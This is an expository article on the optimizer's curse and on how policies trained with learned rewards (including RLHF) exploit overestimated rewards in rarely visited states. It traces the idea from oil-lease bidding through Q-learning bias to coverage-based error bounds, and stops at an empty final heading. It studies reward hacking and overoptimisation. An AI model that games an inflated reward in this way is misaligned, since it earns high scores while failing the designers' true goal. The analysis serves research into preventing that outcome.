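# The optimizer's curse and the exploitation of reward errors in rarely visited states

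## Rewards, policies and the states a policy visits

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in which someone estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate, and finds that it is worth less, on average, than estimated. The same effect can occur in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When the reward is itself an estimate, training tends to push the program into the situations where the estimate is most inflated, and these are often situations that were rare in the data used to make the estimate.

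Designers work with estimated rewards because they can seldom write down the reward they want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear how, and a rough substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what the designer wanted. The true reward is the one the designer has in mind, and the learned reward is the estimate used in training. The reward error in a given situation is the learned reward minus the true reward, so a positive error is an overestimate.

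### The decision process and the return

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. At each time step the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the physics of the room determines the transitions.

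A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Turning a heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to decide whether to turn it on.

To compare policies one needs a single number for each. Rewards arrive over many steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later ones count: a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the normalised return of a policy π as

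J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × expected value of [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The factor 1 − γ in front is a convenience that makes the weights add up to 1, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A policy that earns 0.5 at every step then has a return of 0.5, whatever the discount factor.

### Return as an average over visited states

The return can also be computed without following the policy through time, and most of the theory of reward errors relies on this second form. For each pair of state and action, take the probability that the policy is in that state and takes that action at step t, weight it by (1 − γ)γᵗ, and add up over all steps:

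μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

This is the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action. The shares sum to 1. (Some papers leave out the factor 1 − γ, and the total is then 1/(1 − γ), as a short proof in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) confirms.)

The link to the return takes one step. At time t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times R(s, a). The reward of a pair is the same whenever the visit happens, so one can collect every term that contains R(s, a), and what multiplies it is exactly μ(s, a). Hence

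J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

The normalised return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. In the thermostat case, suppose γ is 0.9 and the room is too cold for the first two steps and within range from then on. The two cold steps have weights 0.1 and 0.09, so the remaining steps have a total weight of 0.81. The reward is 0 on the cold steps and 1 on the rest, so the normalised return is 0.81.

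*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates a standard theorem from Puterman's textbook that every stationary policy, meaning one that does not change over time, has an occupancy measure μ, and that every occupancy measure gives a policy when μ(s, a) is divided by the total share of time spent in s. A distribution over states and actions is an occupancy measure only if the time spent in each state matches what flows into it from the starting distribution and from other states. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) calls these conditions Bellman flow constraints. In a finite problem, the distributions that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the search for an optimal policy as a search for the best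 point in that solid. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing where to spend time, within the limits the environment sets. Because the return is a weighted sum of the entries of μ, some corner of the solid always attains the maximum, and the objective itself does not favour a policy that spreads its visits.

The same formula shows how a reward error enters. Compute a policy's return with the learned reward, compute it again with the true reward, and subtract:

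J(π, learned) − J(π, true) = Σ μ(s, a) × error(s, a)

The error in a policy's score under the learned reward is the average reward error over the states and actions the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. A very large error in a state the policy never reaches has no effect on the score. When the policy changes, the weights change too, and the same error may then dominate the average.

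### How people's comparisons become a reward

Learned rewards most often come from human judgement. People find it hard to score behaviour on an absolute scale, so Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to watch two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and indicate which they preferred. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and an entire experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time.

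Turning such choices into numbers requires an assumption about how preferences arise. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that each item has a hidden score r and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) shows that this probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). It is one half when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by 1, and about 0.88 when A leads by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. They score a clip by summing the learned rewards over its steps.

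Fitting is then ordinary supervised learning. A neural network assigns the scores, the formula converts them into predicted probabilities, and training adjusts the network to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the human's choice, so it is about 0.31 if that probability was 0.73 and about 1.31 if it was 0.27.

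Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot determine its overall level. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. Leaving the level undetermined does no harm in itself, since adding a constant does not change which policy is best.

The model's other assumptions matter more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three that real data often violate: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, and they do not depend on who is judging. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better. When the data do follow the model, fitting it recovers the true parameters, as shown by a long line of work cited in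 *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). However, this result applies to large datasets, and even a large dataset may contain very few comparisons from some part of the state space.

### A language model answering a prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this recipe to language models, with a much simpler decision process. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and together they make up a complete episode. As Lambert explains, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so there are no transitions to model and no reason to discount future rewards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a degenerate decision process with a horizon of one step. Theorists call it a "contextual bandit".

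In this one-step case, the occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives to the response. Training only moves probability between responses and doesn't change which prompts arrive, so the counterpart of a rarely visited state is a rarely produced response.

A language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. The standard design also gives every possible response a probability above zero. The starting model can therefore produce any response, but it would produce most of them so rarely that no realistic sample would contain them.

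The simplification fails for agents that browse, run code or call tools over many steps. Zhang and colleagues model these agents with a full multi-step process in which the agent sees only part of the state. An action in this process also affects which states come next, so a change of policy can lead to states, as well as responses, that the original policy rarely visited.

### Fitted on one distribution, used on another

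In RLHF, the clips or responses that people compare usually come from the model as it stands before reinforcement learning begins, called the reference policy. The states and actions on which the reward was fitted make up the training distribution, which here is the reference policy's output. The fitting loss is an average over that output. A kind of response that appears in one comparison out of ten thousand has a ten-thousandth of the weight in that average, so the network can be badly wrong about it while barely raising the loss.

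Optimisation then changes the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited data, the reward model converges to the best approximation of human preferences on the reference policy's samples. Later training steps need the best approximation on the current policy's samples, and the two typically coincide only at the first step. This argument assumes that the network cannot represent human preferences exactly. A network that could would avoid the problem with unlimited data, but with a finite dataset it would still have few examples from thinly covered regions.

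They also built a small demonstration with a single state, actions that are points in a square, a bumpy true reward, and a reward network with only four hidden units. They measured accuracy by how often the learned and true rewards agreed on which of two actions drawn from the current policy was better. Accuracy was high at the start and fell quickly as the policy moved. The policy's true reward rose at first and then declined. The stage at which the learned reward still climbs while the true reward falls is called overoptimisation. Four hidden units are too few to fit that surface well, so the demonstration shows the mechanism but not how often it occurs in large systems.

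One natural repair is to reweight the old comparisons so that those the current policy would be likely to produce count for more. When Ackermann and colleagues did this on a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a reference text rose from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model in place of humans. Part of the gain came from other changes to the procedure. But such weights vary so widely that in the language-model experiments the researchers had to raise them to the power 0.001, which shrinks a weight of a million to about 1.01. Reweighting also cannot supply comparisons that nobody collected. Christiano and colleagues had instead asked people for new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, which is more expensive.

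Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does poorly on new samples of the kind it was trained on, so testing it on a held-out set will reveal the problem. The difficulty here is counterfactual, because the data do not show what would happen under choices that the reference policy hardly ever made, and a held-out set from the same source has the same gaps. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point. A learned reward that generalises well on the reference policy's data should correlate with the true reward there, but it may be wrong by any amount in states that policy seldom visits. Theorists measure the mismatch between a policy and the data with a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy favours choices that are missing from the data. Practitioners usually restrain the policy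 with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Failure is not inevitable, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, as the policy and trained it on tasks with an answer key, so the researchers could check the reward on all 25,600 responses from each training run. Average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. But the test was fairly easy. Training used groups of eight answers, and in 57% of the groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from and presumably little pressure to find the reward's weak points.

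### A worked example

A made-up one-step problem has 101 states, one common and 100 rare. A policy assigns a probability to each state and may put all the probability on a single state. The reference policy visits the common state with probability 0.99 and each rare state with probability 0.0001. The learned reward is exact in every state except one of the rare ones.

| State | Number of states | Reference policy's probability, each | True reward | Learned reward |
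|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, scored correctly | 99 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, overestimated | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The reference policy has a true return of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The policy that maximises the learned reward always goes to the overestimated state and has a true return of 0.

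## Why the option that looks best disappoints, 1971 to 2006

The example above was built to include an overestimated rare state. Similar errors also arise naturally whenever someone compares several noisy estimates and picks the highest. Oil industry engineers described this effect long before anyone trained a policy on a learned reward.

### Oil leases and the winner's curse

When companies bid for the right to drill in an area, they all bid for the same oil, and each has to estimate how much there is. The estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has usually overestimated.

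Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published this explanation in 1971, and Thaler (1988) credits them with the first discussion of the "winner's curse". According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to avoid a repeat of a lease sale in which Arco had won everything it bid on and then struggled with its budget for a couple of years. Thaler suggests demonstrating the curse in a classroom by auctioning off a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, because people are cautious. The winning bid will probably still be above it, so the winner can overpay even when the bidders as a group aren't optimistic.

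It is less clear how much money oil companies lost this way. The engineers claimed that returns on offshore leases had been unexpectedly low, but the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that economists have often disputed whether the effect exists in real auctions. Bidders who know about the effect can lower their bids to compensate.

### One decision-maker and many options

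The same thing can happen without any rivals. Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the actual value of a chosen option minus the decision-maker's estimate, so a negative surprise is a disappointment.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of options such as investment projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option disappoints on average even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeated estimates of the same option would average to its true value.

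The proof takes a few lines. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option with the highest true value. Then

estimate(k) − true(k) ≥ estimate(m) − true(k) ≥ estimate(m) − true(m)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than k, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher true value than m. If the study were repeated many times with fresh errors, m would be the same option every time, because it depends only on the true values. Its estimate is unbiased, so the last expression would average zero. The disappointment on the left therefore averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that goes through the proof, adds that the average is exactly zero only if the decision-maker is certain to pick the best option.

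The argument does not require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed. Option k changes from one repetition to the next, depending on which option happens to have a favourable error, and this happens even when the estimates are unbiased.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are each worth exactly 0, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. The highest estimate falls below the true value only if all three do, which happens one time in eight.

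The disappointment grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints the original figures:

| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

For 30 options, the expected highest error is around 2 standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It grows slowly as options are added because very large normal errors are rare. With n options it is never more than √(2 ln n) standard deviations, or about 5.3 for a million options. Distributions with heavier tails can produce much larger errors in the winning option.

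Options that are equally good are the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a standard deviation of 1 for each estimate. The wider the separation Δ, the more often the best option wins and the smaller the disappointment. However, the numbers they printed for this case were wrong. A consultant named Tim Nieman alerted them to the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, traced it to an error in their simulation and gave new figures:

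| Separation Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of 1.0, the disappointment is therefore more than twice what the paper reported. It shrinks as options become easier to tell apart, but much more slowly than the 2006 version suggested.

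The correction doesn't explain what the simulation got wrong, but the old numbers measure how far the winning estimate exceeds the value of the best option, on average. At a separation of 1.0, the winning estimate averages about 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives the 0.22 in the original paper. But the decision-maker doesn't always choose the best option. Wrong choices reduce the value received by 0.32 on average, so the full gap between the winning estimate and the value received is 0.54.

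Those two amounts are different kinds of harm. Someone who expects 1.22 and gets 1 has made a bad forecast, but could not have chosen better. The 0.32 is regret, the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, also separates regret from two versions of the winner's curse, and shows that the best statistical correction depends on which of the three the decision-maker cares about. Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, describes the curse as a problem of optimistic forecasts, not bad decisions. That description is fair when all the estimates are equally reliable, because choosing the highest is then the best anyone can do, but it no longer holds when some estimates are much noisier than others.

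### Why rarely labelled states win

Suppose a designer estimates the reward of each state separately, by averaging the labels people gave it. Every state has a true reward of 0, and each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Ten common states have 10,000 labels each, and 1,000 rare states have one label each.

The standard deviation of an average of N labels is 1/√N. For a common state that is 0.01, and from the table above, the highest of ten such estimates should be about 1.54 × 0.01, or 0.015. For a rare state the standard deviation is 1, and the highest of 1,000 estimates should be about 3.2. A policy that goes wherever the estimate is highest will almost always end up in a rare state, where the estimated reward is about 3.2 and the actual reward is 0.

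Most of this gap comes from the noise in each rare estimate rather than the number of rare states. With only ten rare states, the highest estimate would still be about 1.54, a hundred times the figure for the common ones. Having 1,000 rare states roughly doubles that estimate.

So far the policy has lost nothing, because all states are equally good. If the common states instead have a true reward of 1 and everything else stays the same, the highest estimate among them is about 1.02. The highest among the rare states is still about 3.2, so the policy gives up a certain reward of 1 for a reward of 0. The 100,000 labels on the common states made their estimates very accurate but did not change the outcome. With 25 labels on each rare state, the highest estimate among the rare states would be about 0.65, and the policy would almost always choose a common state.

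Optimisation tends to select rare states because their estimates vary far more than those of common states, even though nothing in the policy favours rarity itself. Most rare states have unremarkable estimates, and about half have estimates below the truth. But the top of the ranking consists almost entirely of rare states whose labels happened to be too high.

### Shrinking the uncertain estimates

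As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the true values before seeing the estimates, then uses Bayes' rule to update it, treating the estimates as evidence. This gives each option a posterior mean, its expected true value given everything observed, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

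If the prior and the errors are both normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = b × estimate + (1 − b) × prior mean

b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values under the prior, and s is the standard deviation of the error in that option's estimate. When s is much smaller than τ, b is close to 1 and the correction hardly changes the estimate, but when s is much larger, b is close to 0 and the correction moves the estimate almost to the prior mean. *SAGE* (2026), a method that repeatedly promotes the best-scoring of several candidate prompts for a language model, uses this correction to avoid overstating progress. The measurement noise was larger than the real differences between candidates, so b was below one half and the correction was substantial.

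Choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the decision-maker knows only the estimates when choosing. A posterior mean is right on average given those estimates, and since they also determine which option wins, the winner's posterior mean is right on average too. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that, on average, the option with the highest posterior mean is worth at least as much as the one with the highest raw estimate. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, they shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The choice can change when the noise differs between options, as it does between common and rare states.

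All of this depends on the prior being right. Take the case where common states are worth 1 and rare states 0, and use a prior mean of 0:

| Prior standard deviation τ | Highest common estimate after shrinking | Highest rare estimate after shrinking | State chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.03 | Common |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.65 | Common |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.62 | Rare |
| No shrinking | 1.02 | 3.24 | Rare |

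The true values in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A designer who uses that figure in the prior makes the right choice and predicts its reward well. One who assumes a standard deviation ten times as large still sends the policy to a rare state. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors are generally too wide because they reflect ignorance, so some disappointment usually remains.

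One response is to learn the prior from the data, using the spread of all the estimates to infer how much the true values differ. Smith and Winkler suggested a hierarchical prior of this kind, and *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) extends the idea by letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments. This helps if the options are similar enough that the well-measured ones help estimate the rest. Such similarity is a strong assumption for rare states, which may be rare because they are unusual.

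Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't use any. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest error, measured in units of that option's own uncertainty. If the minimum is 0.5, a common state with an estimate of 1 could be off by 50 units and still reach it, since (1 − 0.5)/0.01 = 50. The best rare state could be off by only 2.7, so the rule picks the common state. But if the minimum is 1.5, no common state appears to reach it, and the rule picks a rare one. Setting the minimum therefore takes judgement, as choosing a prior did. Reinforcement learning researchers later developed penalties for uncertainty that share this approach.

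### The same bias in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the optimizer's curse, which occurs even when the reward is correct. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards

reward received + γ × highest Q-value in the next state

The second term is the maximum of several estimates, so it tends to be too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out by how much. Suppose the next state has n equally good actions, and the error in each Q-value is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε. Before discounting, the maximum is too high by an average of

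c = ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions, c is two thirds of the largest possible error. As in Smith and Winkler's examples, the problem is worst when the options are about equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expected such similar options to be common in navigation, where many movements lead to similarly good places, and less common in games, where there are often only a few good moves.

Each maximum feeds into the next, so the errors can accumulate. Q-values have to rise towards a goal to guide an agent there. Discounting makes them rise by reducing the value at every step away from the goal, and overestimation counteracts this. If ε is 0.3 and there are five actions, the overestimate c is 0.2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a state one step back from a value of 1 gets a value of 0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08, so the agent has no reason to move forward. Thrun and Schwartz showed that, if the maximum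 overestimation occurs at every step, learning should fail whenever γ is above 1/(1 + c), here about 0.83.

They tested this with a simulated robot that had to find its way around an obstacle. With their best-performing method, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. One of the less successful neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

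Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, connected Q-learning's overestimates to Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse and to the winner's curse in auctions. He tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates, with the learning rate set so that each value is a plain average of its updates, the estimated value of every bet was between $22.63 and $22.67. Another learning rate reduced this to about $9.60. The estimates can grow this large because, with his discount factor of 0.95, an excess of one dollar at every step adds up to $20.

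His solution was to train two sets of Q-values on separate experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. A lucky error in the first set can still affect which action wins, but there is no reason to expect the same error in the second set. Double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum value, because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one, and an unbiased estimate of its value is then too low on average. It did much better on roulette, though *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

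In ordinary Q-learning, as van Hasselt notes, an agent that favours high values will try overestimated actions more often, which can reduce the overestimation because the environment keeps supplying real rewards. But a fixed learned reward that is too high in some state stays too high however often the policy visits it, and more training makes those visits more frequent.

### When the errors are not noise

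The label example treats each state as a separate measurement with its own random error. But a neural network uses the same parameters to score every state, so a label for one state changes the scores of others, and the errors are correlated.

Correlated errors can be harmless. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overestimated on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. A constant error in a learned reward is also harmless. But correlation doesn't prevent disappointment if the network overestimates one whole region and not the others. The policy can then find many overestimated states next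 to one another, and doesn't need to find a single state whose label happens to be too high.

Some errors do not average out, which is a more serious problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that earlier work on the curse mostly assumed random noise around a correct model, and they identify two sources of systematic error.

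One source of error is a reward model that cannot represent the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues showed that more data from the same source would not fix this. For example, people might prefer longer answers up to a certain length, then like them less as they get longer still. If nearly all the labelled answers are short, a straight line fits them well, but it keeps rising at lengths where the true reward falls.

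The other source is regularisation, which constrains a flexible model so that it doesn't fit noise. Where data are scarce, it tends to pull predictions towards a default value, much as Bayesian shrinkage does, so it overestimates rare states that are much worse than the default. Suppose a rare state has a true reward of −5, the model shrinks its estimate to a fifth of that on average, and the best common state is worth −2. The rare state's average estimate is then −1, so the policy chooses it and gets 3 less reward than the common state would give, even if no label is too high by chance.

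Using separate data to choose an option and to evaluate it, as in Double Q-learning, removes the bias that comes from random noise. It doesn't help here, because a second model of the same type, trained on similar data, will tend to make the same mistakes. Bastani and colleagues showed this in theory, then tested the usual evaluation methods on a simulation of refugee resettlement, where an algorithm assigns people to cities to improve their chances of finding work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. Standard methods still produced estimated gains of around 60%, and the estimates were stable. Published studies that used similar methods on real resettlement data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the teams has since produced new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

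The corrections for noise are valid when each option has its own unbiased average, as in a simple A/B test of a few product versions or in the label example. But a learned reward for a robot or a language model has to score situations that nobody labelled. Its errors there depend on how the network generalises, and the number of labels is only a rough guide to their size.

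## From the largest reward error to the average one, 1990s to 2010s

The bound that theorists can prove on the return lost to errors in a learned reward depends on how they measure those errors. Older theorems used the largest error over all states, which gives a simple guarantee that designers can rarely check. From 2003, theorists began to use the average error over the training data instead, combined with a measure of how far a policy departs from those data.

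### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true reward at every state and action. The smallest such ε is the uniform error. If we use the learned reward to calculate a policy's normalised return, the error in the result is the average of the reward errors, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure. Every reward error lies between −ε and ε, so the normalised return of any policy is off by at most ε.

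For the discounted total without the factor 1 − γ, the limit is ε/(1 − γ), or 10 when the uniform error is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

The bound on regret takes one more step. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest learned return. Adding and subtracting their learned returns gives

regret = [ J(π*, true) − J(π*, learned) ] + [ J(π*, learned) − J(π̂, learned) ] + [ J(π̂, learned) − J(π̂, true) ]

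The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward underestimates the best policy's return, and the last is the amount by which it overestimates the chosen policy's return. The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest learned return. Each of the other two is at most ε, so the regret is at most 2ε, or 2ε/(1 − γ) for the discounted total.

This bound is the best possible if only the uniform error is known. For example, a single state that repeats forever might have two actions, A with a true reward of 2ε and B with a true reward of 0, while the learned reward is ε for both. Neither error exceeds ε and the two actions tie, so an optimiser may well choose B, which loses 2ε at every step compared with A.

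However, a constant reward error causes no regret, even if it is large. Adding a constant to the learned reward therefore leaves the regret unchanged, and choosing the constant that minimises the uniform error shows that the regret (in normalised return) is at most the difference between the highest and lowest reward errors.

### Errors in the value function

The best-known bound of this kind concerns a different error. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered an agent with an estimate of the optimal value function, V*(s), which is the discounted total that the best policy earns from state s onwards. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If the estimate is within ε of V* everywhere, the agent loses at most

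2γε / (1 − γ)

This bound is slightly tighter than one in a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas. Singh and Yee wanted to know whether small errors in a neural network's value estimates could produce arbitrarily bad behaviour, and the theorem rules that out. They interpret it to mean that the agent loses, per time step, at most about twice the approximation error.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly. A corollary lets the rewards be wrong by up to α as well, which raises the limit to (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). This equals the direct bound for a learned reward, 2α/(1 − γ), only if ε is zero, meaning that the agent knows V* exactly. An agent that has only a learned reward computes its values from that reward, so they can be wrong by as much as α/(1 − γ). Substituting this for ε gives 2α/(1 − γ)², which is a hundred times larger than the direct bound when the discount factor is 0.99.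 The corollary is looser because it allows the errors in the values to follow any pattern, whereas this agent's errors all come from one wrong reward function.

Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still fail badly. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. Reaching the goal is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a policy that never gets there has a regret of only 0.005.

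They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate ε in practice, because that would require knowing V*. Instead, they suggest updating every value estimate once, using the reward and the estimated value of the next state, and seeing how much the estimates change. If the largest change is δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). This check works because the update uses the true reward. A designer who has only a learned reward can make the values perfectly consistent with it and still know nothing about how far it is from the true reward.

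### Why data cannot certify the largest error

To establish a uniform error of ε, a designer must know something about the true reward in every state. In the worked example with 100 rare states, the reference policy visits each of them with probability 0.0001. If people label 10,000 states drawn from that policy, the probability that a particular rare state is never labeled is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so on average about 37 of the rare states have no label. The labels would be the same whether the true reward in one of those states were 0, 1 or −1,000.

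This problem is much worse for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and any dataset can include only a tiny fraction of them.

Designers can still draw conclusions about unlabelled states if they make assumptions. If the true reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, for example, labels in one region determine the reward in another. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption being true. The straight line fitted to short answers in the earlier example is such a weighted sum, and it fails for long answers.

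Another problem was that the bounds of the time depended on the maximum error, while most fitting methods, such as linear regression, minimise a weighted average of squared errors. Munos (2003) raised this objection in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*. Szepesvári and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, called it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require a good approximation over the whole state space.

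### A bound from the average error

Let d(s, a) be the probability of a state and action under the training distribution. The average error is the root-mean-square reward error under d:

average error = √( Σ d(s, a) × error(s, a)² )

Squared-error fitting reduces this quantity, and a designer can estimate it by collecting reliable scores for a random sample from the training distribution. Using it requires relating the states that a policy visits to the states in the data, which can be done with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality: for any two lists of numbers x and y, the sum of the products xy is at most √(Σx²) × √(Σy²).

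The error in a policy's score is Σ μ(s, a) × error(s, a), where μ is the occupancy measure. Take x to be μ/√d and y to be √d × error. Their product is μ × error, so

|J(π, learned) − J(π, true)| ≤ √( Σ μ²/d ) × √( Σ d × error² )

The second factor is the average error. The sum inside the first factor is the coverage coefficient of the policy, written C(π):

C(π) = Σ μ(s, a) × [ μ(s, a) / d(s, a) ]

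It is the average, over what the policy visits, of the policy's visiting probability divided by the training distribution's. The result is

|J(π, learned) − J(π, true)| ≤ √C(π) × average error

For the discounted total, one again divides the right-hand side by 1 − γ.

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals 1 when the policy visits states and actions exactly as often as they occur in the training data, and it is larger for every other policy. It is infinite if the policy ever visits a state-action pair that has zero probability under the training distribution. The coefficient is one plus the chi-squared divergence between the policy's distribution μ and the training distribution d, because that divergence, Σ d × (μ/d − 1)², expands to C(π) − 1.

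Suppose a policy visits only part of the training distribution, with total probability p, and keeps the proportions within that part unchanged. Its visiting probabilities there are 1/p times those in the data, so its coverage coefficient is 1/p. A language model that produced only the best tenth of the reference policy's responses, in the same proportions, would have a coefficient of 10, and the error in its estimated reward would be at most 3.2 times the average error.

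Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the same bound for language models trained with human feedback, though they define the coefficient as the square root of the one used here. Their version also allows for a change in the prompts, in which case the overall coefficient is at most the coefficient for the prompts multiplied by the policy's largest coefficient on any single prompt. If coding questions made up a tenth of the labelled prompts but make up all the prompts in use, the coefficient for the prompts is 10. A policy with a coefficient of 100 on each prompt could then have an overall coefficient of 1,000, raising the possible error from 10 to about 32 times the average error.

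Tang and his co-authors also point out that a designer usually can't determine the average error from pairwise preference labels. The labels record which of two responses a person preferred, but the average error depends on the true reward of each. So although the average error is easier to estimate than the uniform error, a designer still needs more than the usual data to measure it.

### The rare-state example again

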